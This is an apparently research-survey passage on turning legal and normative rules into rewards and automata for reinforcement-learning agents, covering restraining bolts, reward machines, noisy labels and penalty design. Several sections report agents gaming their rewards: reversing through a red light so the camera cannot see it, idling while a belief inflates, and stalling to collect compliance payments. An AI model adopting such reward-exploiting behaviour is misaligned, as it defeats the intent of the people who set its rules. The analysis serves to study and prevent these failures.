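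Besides the ban on the centre cell, the exception for a green sign and the duty to leave after a violation, the rulebook has rules for yellow and red signs. Early in the run, the sign turns yellow, and the arm must first push the cube into one of two yellow cells. If the cube gets there without passing through the centre, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. If it has passed through the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

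The arm's planner receives a camera image and readings from the arm itself, but not the position of the cube. At each step, it builds a tree of possible plans with up to three pushes. A world model predicts the result of each push, and a probe reads the cube's position from the prediction. The arm carries out the first push of the chosen plan, and the planner starts again. The sign, however, responds to the cube's true position. Three types of agent differ in how they treat a push that would put the cube in an illegal position:

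- The "realistic" agent ignores the law and chooses the plan that ends closest to the goal.
- The "social" agent discards every such push.
- The "deviant" agent accepts a violation if it brings the cube more than half a cell length closer to the goal.

Waldner and colleagues counted a run as compliant if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell. The social agent complied in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. In its runs, a violation turned the sign red and stopped the arm, so it reached the goal only 66.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent and 95.8% for the deviant one.

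Another agent followed the same rules as the social agent but used the simulator's true positions, and it complied in 93% of runs. The difference of 28.3 percentage points between the two agents is therefore due to grounding errors, not to the rules or the planner. These errors include mistakes in predicting where a push will send the cube, so more accurate perception alone might not remove the whole difference.

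The median distance between the predicted and true positions was 1.9 cm, and the mean was 3.1 cm. A 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has only about 2 cm of room on each side, so even a typical error can put an edge across the cell's boundary. One prediction in ten was off by at least 6.7 cm, half the width of a cell, and one in a hundred by at least 19 cm, more than the full width.

When the planner added a 4 cm safety margin around the cube, compliance rose substantially, to 88.7%, and the cube also reached the goal more often. The margin can't grow much further in this set-up, because a cube in a cell next to the centre can get no more than 4.3 cm away from it without leaving the grid, which is also forbidden. No practical margin could cover the 19 cm errors. For these, Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error bounds from past mistakes.

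Grounding errors also gave the agents duties to make up for violations they hadn't committed. The social agent received the duty to leave the centre cell 129 times. The cube was there illegally in 61 of these cases, and the probe had misjudged the cube's position in the other 68. For the deviant agent, 57 of 141 such duties were false. The compliance rate doesn't reflect these errors, because a cube that is already outside the cell doesn't violate the duty to leave it.

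### What "not in the cell" means

Even with perfect perception, someone has to decide what "the cube is not in cell 4" means physically. It could refer to the cube's centre or to its whole footprint. It could apply along the cube's entire path or only where the cube comes to rest between pushes. Waldner and colleagues call the choice between such readings the ontological isomorphism gap, as opposed to the grounding isomorphism gap, which is due to errors of perception. They rescored the same runs under four readings of the ban on the centre cell:

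| Agent | Centre, at rest | Centre, whole path | Footprint, at rest | Footprint, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 97.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| Deviant | 68.0% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Realistic | 35.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.3% |

The choice of reading changes the social agent's compliance by up to 32.3 percentage points, although the cube moved in the same way. This is more than the 28.3 points by which grounding errors lower it. The deviant agent scores better under the most lenient reading than the social agent does under the strictest. A manufacturer and a regulator could therefore report very different figures for the same machine without either making a mistake.

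The figures show only differences in scoring, because Waldner and colleagues did not run the agents again under each reading. A planner that had to keep only the cube's centre out of the cell would presumably have chosen paths that cut more corners. They also observe that the number of possible readings became clear only when they built the environment and tried to enforce the rule in it, which a legislator drafting the rule would not do. They propose that each rule should come with the physical definition its drafters intended. Maierhofer and colleagues faced the same kind of decision when they defined "congestion" by a number of cars and a speed.

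### The log and a rule inserted mid-run

For every legal decision, the system records the rule that applied, the atoms it relied on and the verdict. Because the study took place in a simulator, Waldner and colleagues could compare this log with the cube's true positions and separate failures of perception from failures of reasoning. They identified the 68 false repair duties this way.

The log also shows whether the rules affected the agent's choices. When the ban was in force and the cube was outside the centre, the social agent moved it in at the next step in 7.4% of cases, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green. The realistic agent moved the cube in despite the ban in 72.7% of cases. Each legal decision took only 16.6 milliseconds, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push.

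The log's compliance figures probably overstate how often the social agent met real repair duties. According to the log, it met 113 of its 129 repair duties, or 87.6%. A duty counts as met if the cube was where the duty required it to be, so the 113 presumably include the 68 false cases, in which the cube was outside the cell all along. If so, the agent met only 45 of its 61 real repair duties, or 74%. The realistic agent's figures fit this interpretation, since it ignored the law and still met 59 repair duties, and 58 of its repair duties were false.

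In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues changed the law during the run. At the third time step they turned the sign white and added a rule that a white sign obliges the arm to return the cube to its starting cell. The cube was then in the centre cell in 152 of the 400 runs. In 112 of these, it had been there legally under a green sign, and the change made its position illegal although the cube had not moved. The existing repair duty then applied, and in 114 of the 152 runs the cube was back in a legal cell by the next time step. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs.

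The planner could follow the new rule without retraining because it consults the rulebook at every step. The system could also already read the two things the rule depended on, the colour of the sign and the position of the cube. A rule about the cube's orientation, for example, would have required another probe. Waldner and colleagues had left that probe out and locked the cube's rotation to keep the engineering simple.

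### Training with uncertain labels

In the robot-arm study, the errors affected a planner that applied the rules as it ran. A policy that learns with faulty labels can also learn bad behaviour from them. Li and colleagues studied this in 2024 with reward machines, which are automata that output rewards as they read a trace. In their set-up, the true labels determine the rewards during training, but the agent has to choose its actions from its own observations and the output of a fallible detector, so it has to estimate how much of the task it has completed.

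Naive tracking of the automaton's state treats every label as correct. Independent updating keeps a belief (a probability for each state of the automaton) and revises it after each step as though every label were new evidence. Both methods led to strange behaviour. In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but can't reliably tell gold from a worthless mineral. With naive tracking, it often dug in a nearby cell that it rated 60% likely to contain gold, got the worthless mineral, and set off for the depot.

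With independent updating, the robot dug in the same cell repeatedly. If it rates a cell 30% likely to contain gold, its belief that it has found gold rises to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, after a second dig, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The actual chance stays at 30%, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. A robot that counted each cell only once learned to dig in several cells, which does improve its chance of finding gold.

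The same errors had worse consequences in tasks that resemble everyday rules. In the driving world, a car with only a forward-facing camera incurred a penalty for running a red light. With naive tracking, the agent often reversed through the red light, so the camera could not see the colour. In another task, an agent had to make sure a kitchen was clean before leaving the house. With independent updating, it often waited in the foyer without ever looking into the kitchen, while its belief that someone had already done the chores grew stronger.

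Li and colleagues obtained much better results by training a neural network to estimate the automaton's state from the whole history. In all their test environments, agents with this network performed about as well as agents that received the true labels. But the training data must include the automaton's true state for the particular task, so a new rule requires newly marked data.

Parac and colleagues later learned the automaton itself from noisy labels, without using true ones. Their method requires the detectors' error rates and reliable information about whether each run succeeded or failed. In most of their tests, only the detector for the first thing the agent had to find was noisy. When its detections were right 80% or 90% of the time, the agents usually did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written automaton, while an earlier method that trusted every label got much worse.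 They still used independent updating, so in their example, an agent that stays at the coffee machine for two more steps goes from 65% to 96% sure that it has been there, without having learned anything new. They report that this had little effect in their experiments, but an agent that can gain from waiting, as in the kitchen task, might well exploit it.

Parac and Ardon improved the belief by measuring how often the labelling model detected each atom correctly and how often it gave a false alarm, and by adding physical constraints, such as that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open. The table gives the success rates for three of their four tasks with a simulated robot arm. In the fourth, putting a cube in the drawer, all methods did about equally well.

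| Task | Labels treated as correct | Independent updating | Measured error rates and constraints | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |
| Close the drawer and the window and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |

The closing task remained difficult because the labelling model was least reliable at recognising a closed drawer or window. Better bookkeeping can compensate for occasional labelling errors, but not for a model that often fails to recognise the condition the task depends on.

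Very low error rates can also matter. Parac and Ardon flipped 2% of the labels in a grid world where the agent had to visit coloured objects in order and avoid triangles. When the agent treated the labels as correct, it succeeded in 70% of runs instead of 95%. With the improved belief, it succeeded in 85%.

Another approach is to write the uncertainty into the rule. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes temporal logics that can express requirements about probabilities, such as how likely the robot is to be in a certain place relative to a landmark. A rule could require a probability of at least 99% that the cube is outside the centre cell. Any guarantee is then also probabilistic, and whoever writes the rule must decide how much risk is acceptable.

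### Recording and testing each atom

Nearly all of these remedies depend on knowing how often each label is wrong. The following procedure gives an auditor a record to check for each atom.

1. Define the atom physically. State which part of which object it refers to, at which moments, and what its value is when the sensor has no clear view. Have the author of the rule approve the definition.
2. Write down how the labelling function arrives at its answer, including the sensor, the version of any model, the training data and any threshold.
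3. Collect test moments from runs of the policy that will be in use, because a trained policy visits different places from a random one. If the atom is rarely true, stage or search for additional cases.
4. Have people, or a more accurate instrument, label these moments according to the definition without seeing the function's output.
5. Count false alarms and misses separately. Use them, together with how often the atom is true in normal operation, to calculate how many detections are genuine.
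6. Check whether errors cluster at certain places, near boundaries or in consecutive steps. If they do, treat a cluster as one error when judging the size of the sample.
7. Work out what the errors mean for each rule over a run of normal length, and then set a threshold or safety margin.
8. Repeat the test when the sensors, the model or the surroundings change, since labels go out of date.

For the centre cell in the robot-arm study, the record might look like this:

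| Entry | in_cell4 |
|---|---|
| Definition | Any part of the cube's footprint is inside the centre cell at any point on its path |
| Source | Camera image, world model, probe for the cube's position, then a test against the cell's borders |
| Position error | Median 1.9 cm; 6.7 cm at the 90th percentile; 19 cm at the 99th |
| Effect on rules | 68 of 129 repair duties were false |
| Not covered | Rotation of the cube; its exact path during a push |
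| Allowance | 4 cm margin |

If the threshold in step 7 is too low, it lets errors through, and if it is too high, it rejects correct detections. *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robots, uses a vision-language model to judge whether a recorded run succeeded. When asked for a plain yes or no, the model approved too many failures. On 40 hand-labelled runs, accepting a "yes" only if the model gave it a probability above 80% greatly reduced false approvals. In a test by Parac and colleagues, where detections were right 80% of the time, a threshold of 70% worked well, but one of 90% rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing.

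Forty runs are enough to detect a large improvement, but not to show that an error rate is low. A detector that makes no mistakes in 40 independent tests could still have a true error rate as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without an error. Over a 200-step run, a "never" rule would require a rate of no more than one false alarm in 3,900 steps, and showing that takes about 11,700 tests without an error.

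## Turning a rule into a training reward

Once a labelling function turns each run into a trace, a program can check the trace against a rule and reward the agent for following the rule. But a reward at the end of a run helps little if the agent can't tell how much progress it has made toward satisfying the rule. Most methods therefore convert the rule into an automaton that tracks this progress, combine the automaton with the agent's environment, and use an ordinary learning algorithm such as Q-learning to learn a policy.

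### From a formula to an automaton

An agent on a five-by-seven grid with two cells marked A and B might be given the rule "visit A before B". The English doesn't specify whether visiting B first breaks the rule. If it doesn't, the rule in LTLf is ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), which means that the agent is at A at some moment and at B at some later moment.

One can build the automaton by asking, after each label, what the agent still has to do. At the start, it has to go to A and then to B. This remains so until a label contains A, and from then on it only has to go to B. After that visit, nothing remains. No trace leads to a fourth answer, so three states are enough:

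| State | Still to do | Next state at A | Next state at B | Next state elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Go to A, then to B | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁ | Go to B | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ | Nothing | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

A trace satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in q₂. If visiting B before A should break the rule, the formula becomes (¬B U A) ∧ ◇B, and the automaton needs a fourth state for traces that can no longer satisfy it.

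The agent then learns in a combined decision process, where each state pairs a cell with an automaton state. When the agent moves, its cell changes with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton takes the transition that matches the new cell's label. The agent earns the reward for the rule when the automaton reaches q₂. The 35 cells and three automaton states make 105 pairs, so with four actions the Q-learning table grows from 140 entries to 420.

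The agent must receive the automaton's state as an input because its position alone is not enough to choose well, as in the coffee run. If A is at the left end of a row and B at the right, an agent in the middle should go left before it has been to A and right afterwards. De Giacomo and colleagues build on a 2018 proof by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi that the agent needs nothing else from the past. For every policy that uses the agent's whole history, some policy for the combined process earns the same reward, and vice versa.

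### How large an automaton can get

Three states are easy to track, but the number of states multiplies when a rule combines duties. Under the party rule of one drink and one snack per guest, each guest has received nothing, a drink, a snack, or both. Those four possibilities give 16 combinations for two guests and about a million for ten, plus a state for runs that have broken the rule.

Some short formulas need much larger automata. Suppose the label at the end of a run must match the label of some earlier moment. A formula can state this with one clause per atom, so its length grows in proportion to the number of atoms. But the automaton reads forwards, and any label could turn out to be the last, so it must record exactly which labels have occurred so far. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ possible labels and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible sets of labels, so the automaton grows doubly exponentially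 with the formula. There are 16 sets for two atoms, 256 for three, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five.

### The restraining bolt

The party robot can't sense the atoms in the host's rule, so a restraining bolt runs the automaton for it. De Giacomo and colleagues define the bolt as a set of possible labels and a list of pairs (φ, r), where r is the reward for satisfying the formula φ. At every step, the bolt reads the current label, updates one automaton per formula, and sends the agent the automata's states and any reward due, but not the label.

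The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its own rewards and those from the bolt, so if the reward for keeping a rule is too small, the best policy breaks it. De Giacomo and colleagues note that whoever sets up the bolt needs to know the rough size of the agent's original rewards, but their paper doesn't cover the choice of scale.

Their main result, Theorem 6, is that an agent can solve the original problem, including its hidden labels, by learning the best policy for a reduced decision process whose states contain only the agent's state and the states of the automata. An engineer could therefore attach a bolt to an existing agent by adding a few inputs and some extra reward.

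De Giacomo and colleagues tested the bolt in simulation on Breakout, the party robot and Sapientino, an educational game. In Sapientino, a small robot moves on a five-by-seven grid that has three cells in each of seven colours, and it beeps to mark a visit. It senses its own position and direction but cannot sense colours.

| Task | Rule | Training time | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks, paddle moves and fires | Clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes | All columns in order |
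| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks, paddle only moves | Same | 1 hour | All columns in order |
| Sapientino, robot moves in any direction | Visit two cells of each colour, colours in a fixed order | 3 minutes | 14 visits |
| Sapientino, robot has to turn | Visit all three cells of each colour, colours in a fixed order | 1 hour | 21 visits |
| Party, two guests | One drink and one snack each, no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes | 4 deliveries |

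All the agents learned with Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, with a discount factor of 0.999, and chose one action in five at random during training. The bolt also gave part of its reward early, as the automaton advanced, so the agents didn't have to satisfy a whole formula before they received any reward. The party robot settled on a compliant policy after about a minute.

The agents learned to follow the rule in every task, but De Giacomo and colleagues had set each time limit long enough for them to do so. The results show that a restraining bolt can work in these settings, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

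### A gap in the proof

The proof of Theorem 6 starts from the whole system: the agent's state s, the label ℓ and the automata's states q. It assumes that s, ℓ and the action a together fix the probabilities of the next state s′ and the next label ℓ′. Because the agent never sees ℓ, the proof has to show that ℓ makes no difference to the expected reward. It observes that q and ℓ′ are enough to compute the next automaton states q′, so ℓ is unnecessary for this purpose. From this it concludes:

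P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

The observation is correct, but the equation doesn't follow from it. The current label doesn't directly influence q′, but the paper's definition of the system allows it to influence s′ and ℓ′. For example, a guest who is fifteen now will still be fifteen at the next step, so the current label helps to predict the next one.

Suppose one guest comes each evening, and the robot stands at the table with a glass of wine. It can serve the wine or move on. It gets a reward of 1 for serving, and the bolt adds 4 at the end of the evening if no minor has received alcohol. Until the robot acts, q and s are the same whatever the guest's age. If it serves the wine, the probability of breaking the rule is 1 for a minor and 0 for an adult, but the right-hand side of the equation can take only one value for both.

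The expected rewards per evening, without discounting, depend on how many guests are minors:

| Policy | Half of guests are minors | One guest in ten is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Always serve | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Never serve | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Serve adults only | 4.5 | 4.9 |

The robot can't serve wine only to adults, because it can't tell who is an adult. If half the guests are minors, it learns to serve no wine. With the same bolt and rewards, if only one in ten is a minor, it learns to serve everyone and breaks the rule on one evening in ten.

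In this example, the value depends on ℓ, contrary to the proof, but learning still finds the best policy open to the robot. The theorem itself becomes false if adults come in by the left door, minors come in by the right, and the robot sees each guest at the door before they sit down. A robot that remembered the door could serve only adults and earn 4.5 when half the guests are minors. De Giacomo and colleagues count such policies as solutions, since their definition of the problem lets a policy use the whole sequence of the robot's states. But in the reduced process a policy reads only the current q and s, which are the same at the table for adults and minors. The best policy there earns 4.0, so solving the reduced process does not solve the original problem.

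The step in the proof can be repaired by also requiring that, given q, s and a, the current label does not help predict the next agent state or automaton state. This condition holds in several common cases. The agent's own state may determine the hidden facts, as in Sapientino, where each cell has a fixed colour, and at the party if each guest stays in a known seat. The automaton may already record the facts that matter, such as who has had a drink. Or a fact may change at random from step to step, so that its current value does not help predict what comes next.

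Breakout doesn't meet the condition, although the bolt worked there. The agent can't see the bricks, and the automaton doesn't need to record how many remain in a half-finished column, so whether the next shot will complete the column depends on something hidden. Either way, the right move is often to keep firing at the column until the signal changes. Violating the condition therefore removes the guarantee but may do little harm in practice. In the guest example, however, the hidden fact is the guest's age, which does change which action is right.

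De Giacomo and colleagues call their assumption about the whole system "quite loose", because one can always add more facts to the label until it holds. But every hidden fact that persists from one step to the next makes the missing condition harder to satisfy. An engineer can restore the condition by giving the agent the relevant sensor or having the bolt send it the guest's age, but this gives up the separation between agent and rulebook that made the bolt attractive.

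Later publications did not close the gap. *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020), a shorter version, still claims the result "under general circumstances" in its abstract. *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) treats the result as proven. It adds that the agents' states and actions may differ completely "as long as they allow to solve the task", which hints at the missing condition but gives no way to check it.

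Newer work on bolts has focused on other problems. *Noisy Restraining Bolt* (2021) uses classifiers to estimate the atoms and factors their probabilities into the reward. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues replaced rewards for compliance with penalties for violations, partly because the original bolt handles conditional duties poorly. Their penalties needed tuning by trial and error, and changing the norms meant retraining. A follow-up by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, addresses this by treating each norm as a separate objective.

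### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a reward machine, the kind of automaton that outputs rewards, by a finite set of states, a starting state, any terminal states, and two functions. One gives the next state for each state and label, and the other gives the reward. In the general version, each state supplies a whole reward function, which can depend on details such as how much force a robot applies. In the simple version, each transition carries a number. For delivering coffee to the office without breaking any decorations, the machine is:

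| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₀ or u₁ | anything else | unchanged | 0 |

An LTLf formula can be turned into a reward machine by attaching a reward to the transitions that complete it. Reward machines can also represent tasks that never end, such as patrolling A, B, C and D in a loop, but they can't count without limit.

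The labelling function here takes only the agent's own states and actions as input, so the label can't depend on facts hidden from the agent, and the problem with the guest's age doesn't arise. For the same reason, a reward machine in this form can't express the host's rule on alcohol unless the robot can sense age.

A bolt sends the agent only the automaton's current state, but here the learning algorithm has the machine's full table, so it can work out what any move would have earned in every other machine state. Suppose the agent steps from (4,5) into the office at (4,4) before it has found any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on the combined states learns only that the move earns nothing in u₀. According to the table, the same move in u₁ would have earned 1 and ended the run, and the algorithm adds this as a second, counterfactual experience. If all Q-values start at 0 and the learning rate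 is 0.5, the value for stepping down from (4,5) in u₁ rises to 0.5, so the agent has learned the last step of its delivery before it has picked up any coffee.

The counterfactual experience is as reliable as the real one because the machine's state doesn't affect how the agent moves through the building. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that Q-learning with such experiences still converges on the best policy.

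### How much faster the agents learn

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared counterfactual experiences with ordinary learning on the combined states. They report the gain mostly as learning curves, without a single speed-up factor. In 60 runs on four office tasks, agents with counterfactual experiences quickly learned to do all four optimally and were far ahead of the others. The lead was smaller when the agents learned only the hardest task. Toro Icarte and colleagues called ordinary Q-learning "hopeless" in a larger world based on Minecraft, where agents had to collect materials and use tools in sequences of up to five steps.

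In one test, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. With counterfactual experiences, it averaged nine laps by the end of training. A hierarchical variant, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine, completed about six because it ran to each point at full speed and overshot. The same short-sightedness makes it choose the nearest coffee machine even when another is better placed for the office.

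The ranking reversed when the robot had to run past four markers to a distant fifth and earned a reward only there. The hierarchical variant reached the fifth marker in under 90 steps. With counterfactual experiences, some runs reached it in 120 steps, but performance was unreliable. Counterfactual experiences help only if the agent, while working on one stage, happens to do something useful for another.

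Faster learning here means fewer steps in the environment, but each step needs more computation because the algorithm updates one table entry for every machine state. The coffee task needs only two updates per step, while the party rule with ten guests would need about a million.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried automatic reward shaping, which computes intermediate rewards from the machine without changing which policies are best. It helped Q-learning in the two grid worlds but not in the continuous environments. It also makes the rewards harder to interpret. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent in the coffee task receives 0.09 for every step before it gets the coffee and 0.1 for every step after. It receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration without coffee and 1.0 for breaking one with it. The agent gains nothing overall by breaking decorations, since wandering forever has the same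 discounted value and delivering the coffee gives a reward of 2.0. But an auditor who read the reward log without knowing this might think that someone had trained the agent to break decorations.

### Machines that nobody wrote

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a rule for it. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes several ways to learn the machine from experience. Some methods search directly for a machine that fits the recorded runs. Another trains the agent on a provisional machine and revises it whenever a run produces a reward the machine did not predict.

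De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues learned automata for restraining bolts from traces of an expert's runs, each marked good or bad. They used Angluin's L* algorithm, which builds an automaton from answers about whether a given trace is acceptable and whether a candidate automaton is right. Their expert could perform the task but not describe it, so the researchers answered these questions from the recorded traces. They treated a trace as acceptable unless it was recorded as bad, and a candidate as right if it accepted every good trace and no bad one.

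De Giacomo and colleagues tested the method on Breakout, Sapientino and a Minecraft task. In Breakout, the expert had a paddle that fired bullets, and the learner had to use the ball. The learned automata typically differed from the original formulas, but the team considered them close enough. They report that the learner mastered the task in all three games, but they give no error rates.

Small differences could still matter for a rulebook. Suppose the records contain a good run that visits the coffee machine and then the office, and a bad run that goes straight to the office. A two-state automaton that accepts a run as soon as the agent has been to the coffee machine fits both. It would reward an agent that got coffee and never delivered it, because the records contain no bad run of that kind. L* builds small automata first, on the reasonable assumption that they generalise better, so the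 choice of bad examples largely determines what the learned rule forbids.

A person can write part of a reward machine and infer the rest from data. Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, had an engineer write the states and transitions, and inferred the sizes of the rewards from a few expert demonstrations. Each state therefore keeps the meaning the engineer gave it. In their example, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up an object. With an ordinary reward machine and hand-picked rewards, the agent had learned nothing useful after five million steps. Adding counters for repeated events, such as opening doors before finding the key, improved the results, and using the inferred rewards improved them further.

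### Whether the learned states match a regulator's words

If a machine is learned from labels, its transitions are still readable because they refer to atoms that people have defined. For example, a reader can see that the machine moves from state 3 to state 4 on "coffee". The states have only numbers, so someone has to work out what they stand for.

The states of a machine learned from rewards may not correspond to any term a regulator uses. A learner that searches for the smallest machine consistent with the rewards distinguishes two histories only if they lead to different rewards later. In the coffee task, a run ends when the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration, and no further reward follows in either case. The learner can therefore merge the two outcomes into a single end state, although a regulator would call one "task completed" and the other "violation". A rule written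 as a formula has less of this problem, because each state of its automaton corresponds to what remains to be done.

Recent methods need less and less input from people. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) reconstructs a reward machine from an optimal policy, without access to the rewards or the machine's states. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers one from raw sequences of states. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* learns even the atoms, so neither the machine's states nor its transitions come with names.

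Larger machines are also hard to learn. *FORM* (2025) reports that learning becomes infeasible quickly as the number of states or atoms grows. It uses first-order logic, which can express a condition such as "every guest has a drink" without a separate atom for each guest.

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) infers both a reward machine and a second machine for how the world changes, in worlds that the agent sees only in part. At the party with two doors, such a machine could have one state for guests who came in on the left and another for those who came in on the right. The robot could then remember which door a guest used, which it needs to do to serve adults only. But the word "minor" would appear nowhere in the machine, and a fifteen-year-old who used the left door would be classed as an adult.

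## Training on duties with conditions, exceptions and conflicts

Many duties apply only under a condition. For example, a car must stop at a crossing if pedestrians are there. The original restraining bolt rewards an agent whenever its trace satisfies the rule. But an "if … then" formula is also true when the "if" part is false, so a car on an empty road satisfies the crossing rule at every moment. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a general-audience summary of research on restraining bolts, uses this example to explain why an agent might prolong its run instead of heading for its destination. Agents in Neufeld and colleagues' 2024 experiments did get stuck in cycles, because every extra step brought another reward.

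### A merchant that gains by stalling

Neufeld and colleagues use a small version of their merchant game to show that this isn't just a matter of choosing the right reward. The map has one dangerous area, one rock and one tree. The merchant gets 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 points for each item it unloads at the market. The rule □(at_tree → ¬extract) bans extracting wood, and the bolt gives r points for every step that complies.

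The merchant starts in the dangerous area. It can fight its way out, or it can try to escape, which always fails. After 15 failed attempts, it loses 50 points. There are three policies to compare:

- **Obey:** fight, take the ore, leave the wood and go to the market.
- **Take the wood:** do the same, but also take the wood and lose one payment of r.
- **Stall:** keep trying to escape until the damage reaches its maximum.

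The merchant reaches the rock after two steps, the tree after four and the market after ten. With discount factor γ, the policies have these values:

Obey: 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

Take the wood: 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

Stall: r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Taking the wood adds 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰ to the discounted return and subtracts rγ⁴. Obeying is therefore better only if r is greater than 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.14 for γ = 0.9.

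Stalling brings five more payments than obeying, but the merchant gives up its earnings and loses 50 points at the end. Obeying is better only if r is less than (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴), or 59.99. No reward is both above 103.14 and below 59.99. The values for three sizes of r show what happens instead:

| r | Obey | Take the wood | Stall | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 336 | 377 | 307 | Take the wood |
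| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 | Stall |
| 120 | 857 | 846 | 943 | Stall |

A different discount factor might help, but engineers have often already tuned it for the agent's main task.

The figure of 103.14 is based on the assumption that the merchant loses only one payment by taking the wood. This doesn't match the paper's definition of the bolt. The automaton for an "always" formula never returns to an accepting state after a violation, so the merchant would lose every later payment too. Obeying would then beat taking the wood at any r above 22.01, and with a reward of 40, for example, obeying would be the best of the three policies.

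However, the paper doesn't consider that the merchant can also try to escape a few times, then fight and carry on as in the obedient policy. Each failed attempt brings another reward and only delays the earnings, which is worthwhile if r is above about 21.62. If the merchant can keep track of its damage, there is still no reward that makes it obey without delay. But the two limits are so close that the result could differ on another map.

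### Penalising violations

Neufeld and colleagues solve the problem with a normative restraining bolt, which penalises violations and gives no reward for compliance. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily leads to a sanction.

The formula for a violation is the negation of the formula for compliance. For the ban on wood, it is ◇(at_tree ∧ extract), which becomes true only when the merchant takes wood from a tree. On the small map, obeying is now worth 75.4 points, stalling is worth −10.3, and taking the wood is worth 143.0 − 0.656p, where p is the penalty. Any penalty above 103.14, however large, makes obeying the best of the three policies.

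An "eventually" formula stays true once it has become true, so without a further change the merchant would pay a penalty at every later step. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation, in a way that depends on the duty:

| Duty | Violation | After a violation, the automaton returns to |
|---|---|---|
| Never take wood from a tree | ◇(at_tree ∧ extract) | Its starting state |
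| After sundown, stay out of dangerous areas until you reach the market | ◇(sundown ∧ (¬at_market U at_danger)) | Its previous state |
| From home, reach the market before sundown | ◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)) | Its starting state |

The merchant receives only one penalty for missing the deadline. But the duty to stay out of dangerous areas remains in force until the merchant reaches the market, so each further step in a dangerous area can bring another penalty.

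A permission works as a reward that cancels a penalty. Suppose the merchant may take wood only if it isn't carrying any. It loses 100 points whenever it takes wood but gains 100 if it had none, so only the first piece is free of a net penalty. This works if only one exception applies at a time. If two permissions covered the same piece and each added 100 points, the merchant would gain 100 points overall by taking it, whereas in defeasible deontic logic the second permission would make no difference.

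Each contrary-to-duty obligation gets its own penalty. Neufeld and colleagues tested this and the other kinds of norm on a larger map, with 5,000 training runs for each rulebook:

| Rulebook | Penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of danger; if attacked there, unload your goods | 5 for entering, 120 for not unloading | It unloaded in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second |
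| Take no wood unless you have none | 100, cancelled by the exception | It took wood once |
| Reach the market before sundown | 50 | It took a shorter, less profitable route |

In the first case, the merchant avoided the second dangerous area, although it could have gathered more resources by going through it. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because after entering the first it would have faced the same penalty either way. The paper shows one learned path for each rulebook, so it demonstrates that the method can produce the intended behaviour, but not how often it fails.

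### Ranking norms and computing the penalties

The team chose these penalties by trial and error. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, for which people only have to rank the norms. The agent learns a separate Q-function for its main task and for each norm. A violation counts as −1 in the Q-function for that norm. The agent chooses the action with the highest combined value:

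Q_task(s, a) + w₁ · Q₁(s, a) + … + w_N · Q_N(s, a)

The weights w₁ to w_N are the penalties. A program computes them before training in three steps:

1. It finds the policies that are best for some choice of weights, using a method called convex hull value iteration.
2. From these, it selects the policy that fits the ranking. This policy has the fewest violations of the top norm, then the fewest violations of the second norm among the remaining policies, and so on.
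3. It solves a linear program to find the smallest weights that make this policy better than all the others by a small margin.

On the small merchant map, obeying is worth 75.4 points without violations, while taking the wood is worth 143.0 points with 0.656 discounted violations. The first step discards stalling, which is worth less than obeying and has no fewer violations. The second selects obeying. The third finds the smallest weight w for which 75.4 is greater than 143.0 − 0.656w, again about 103.14.

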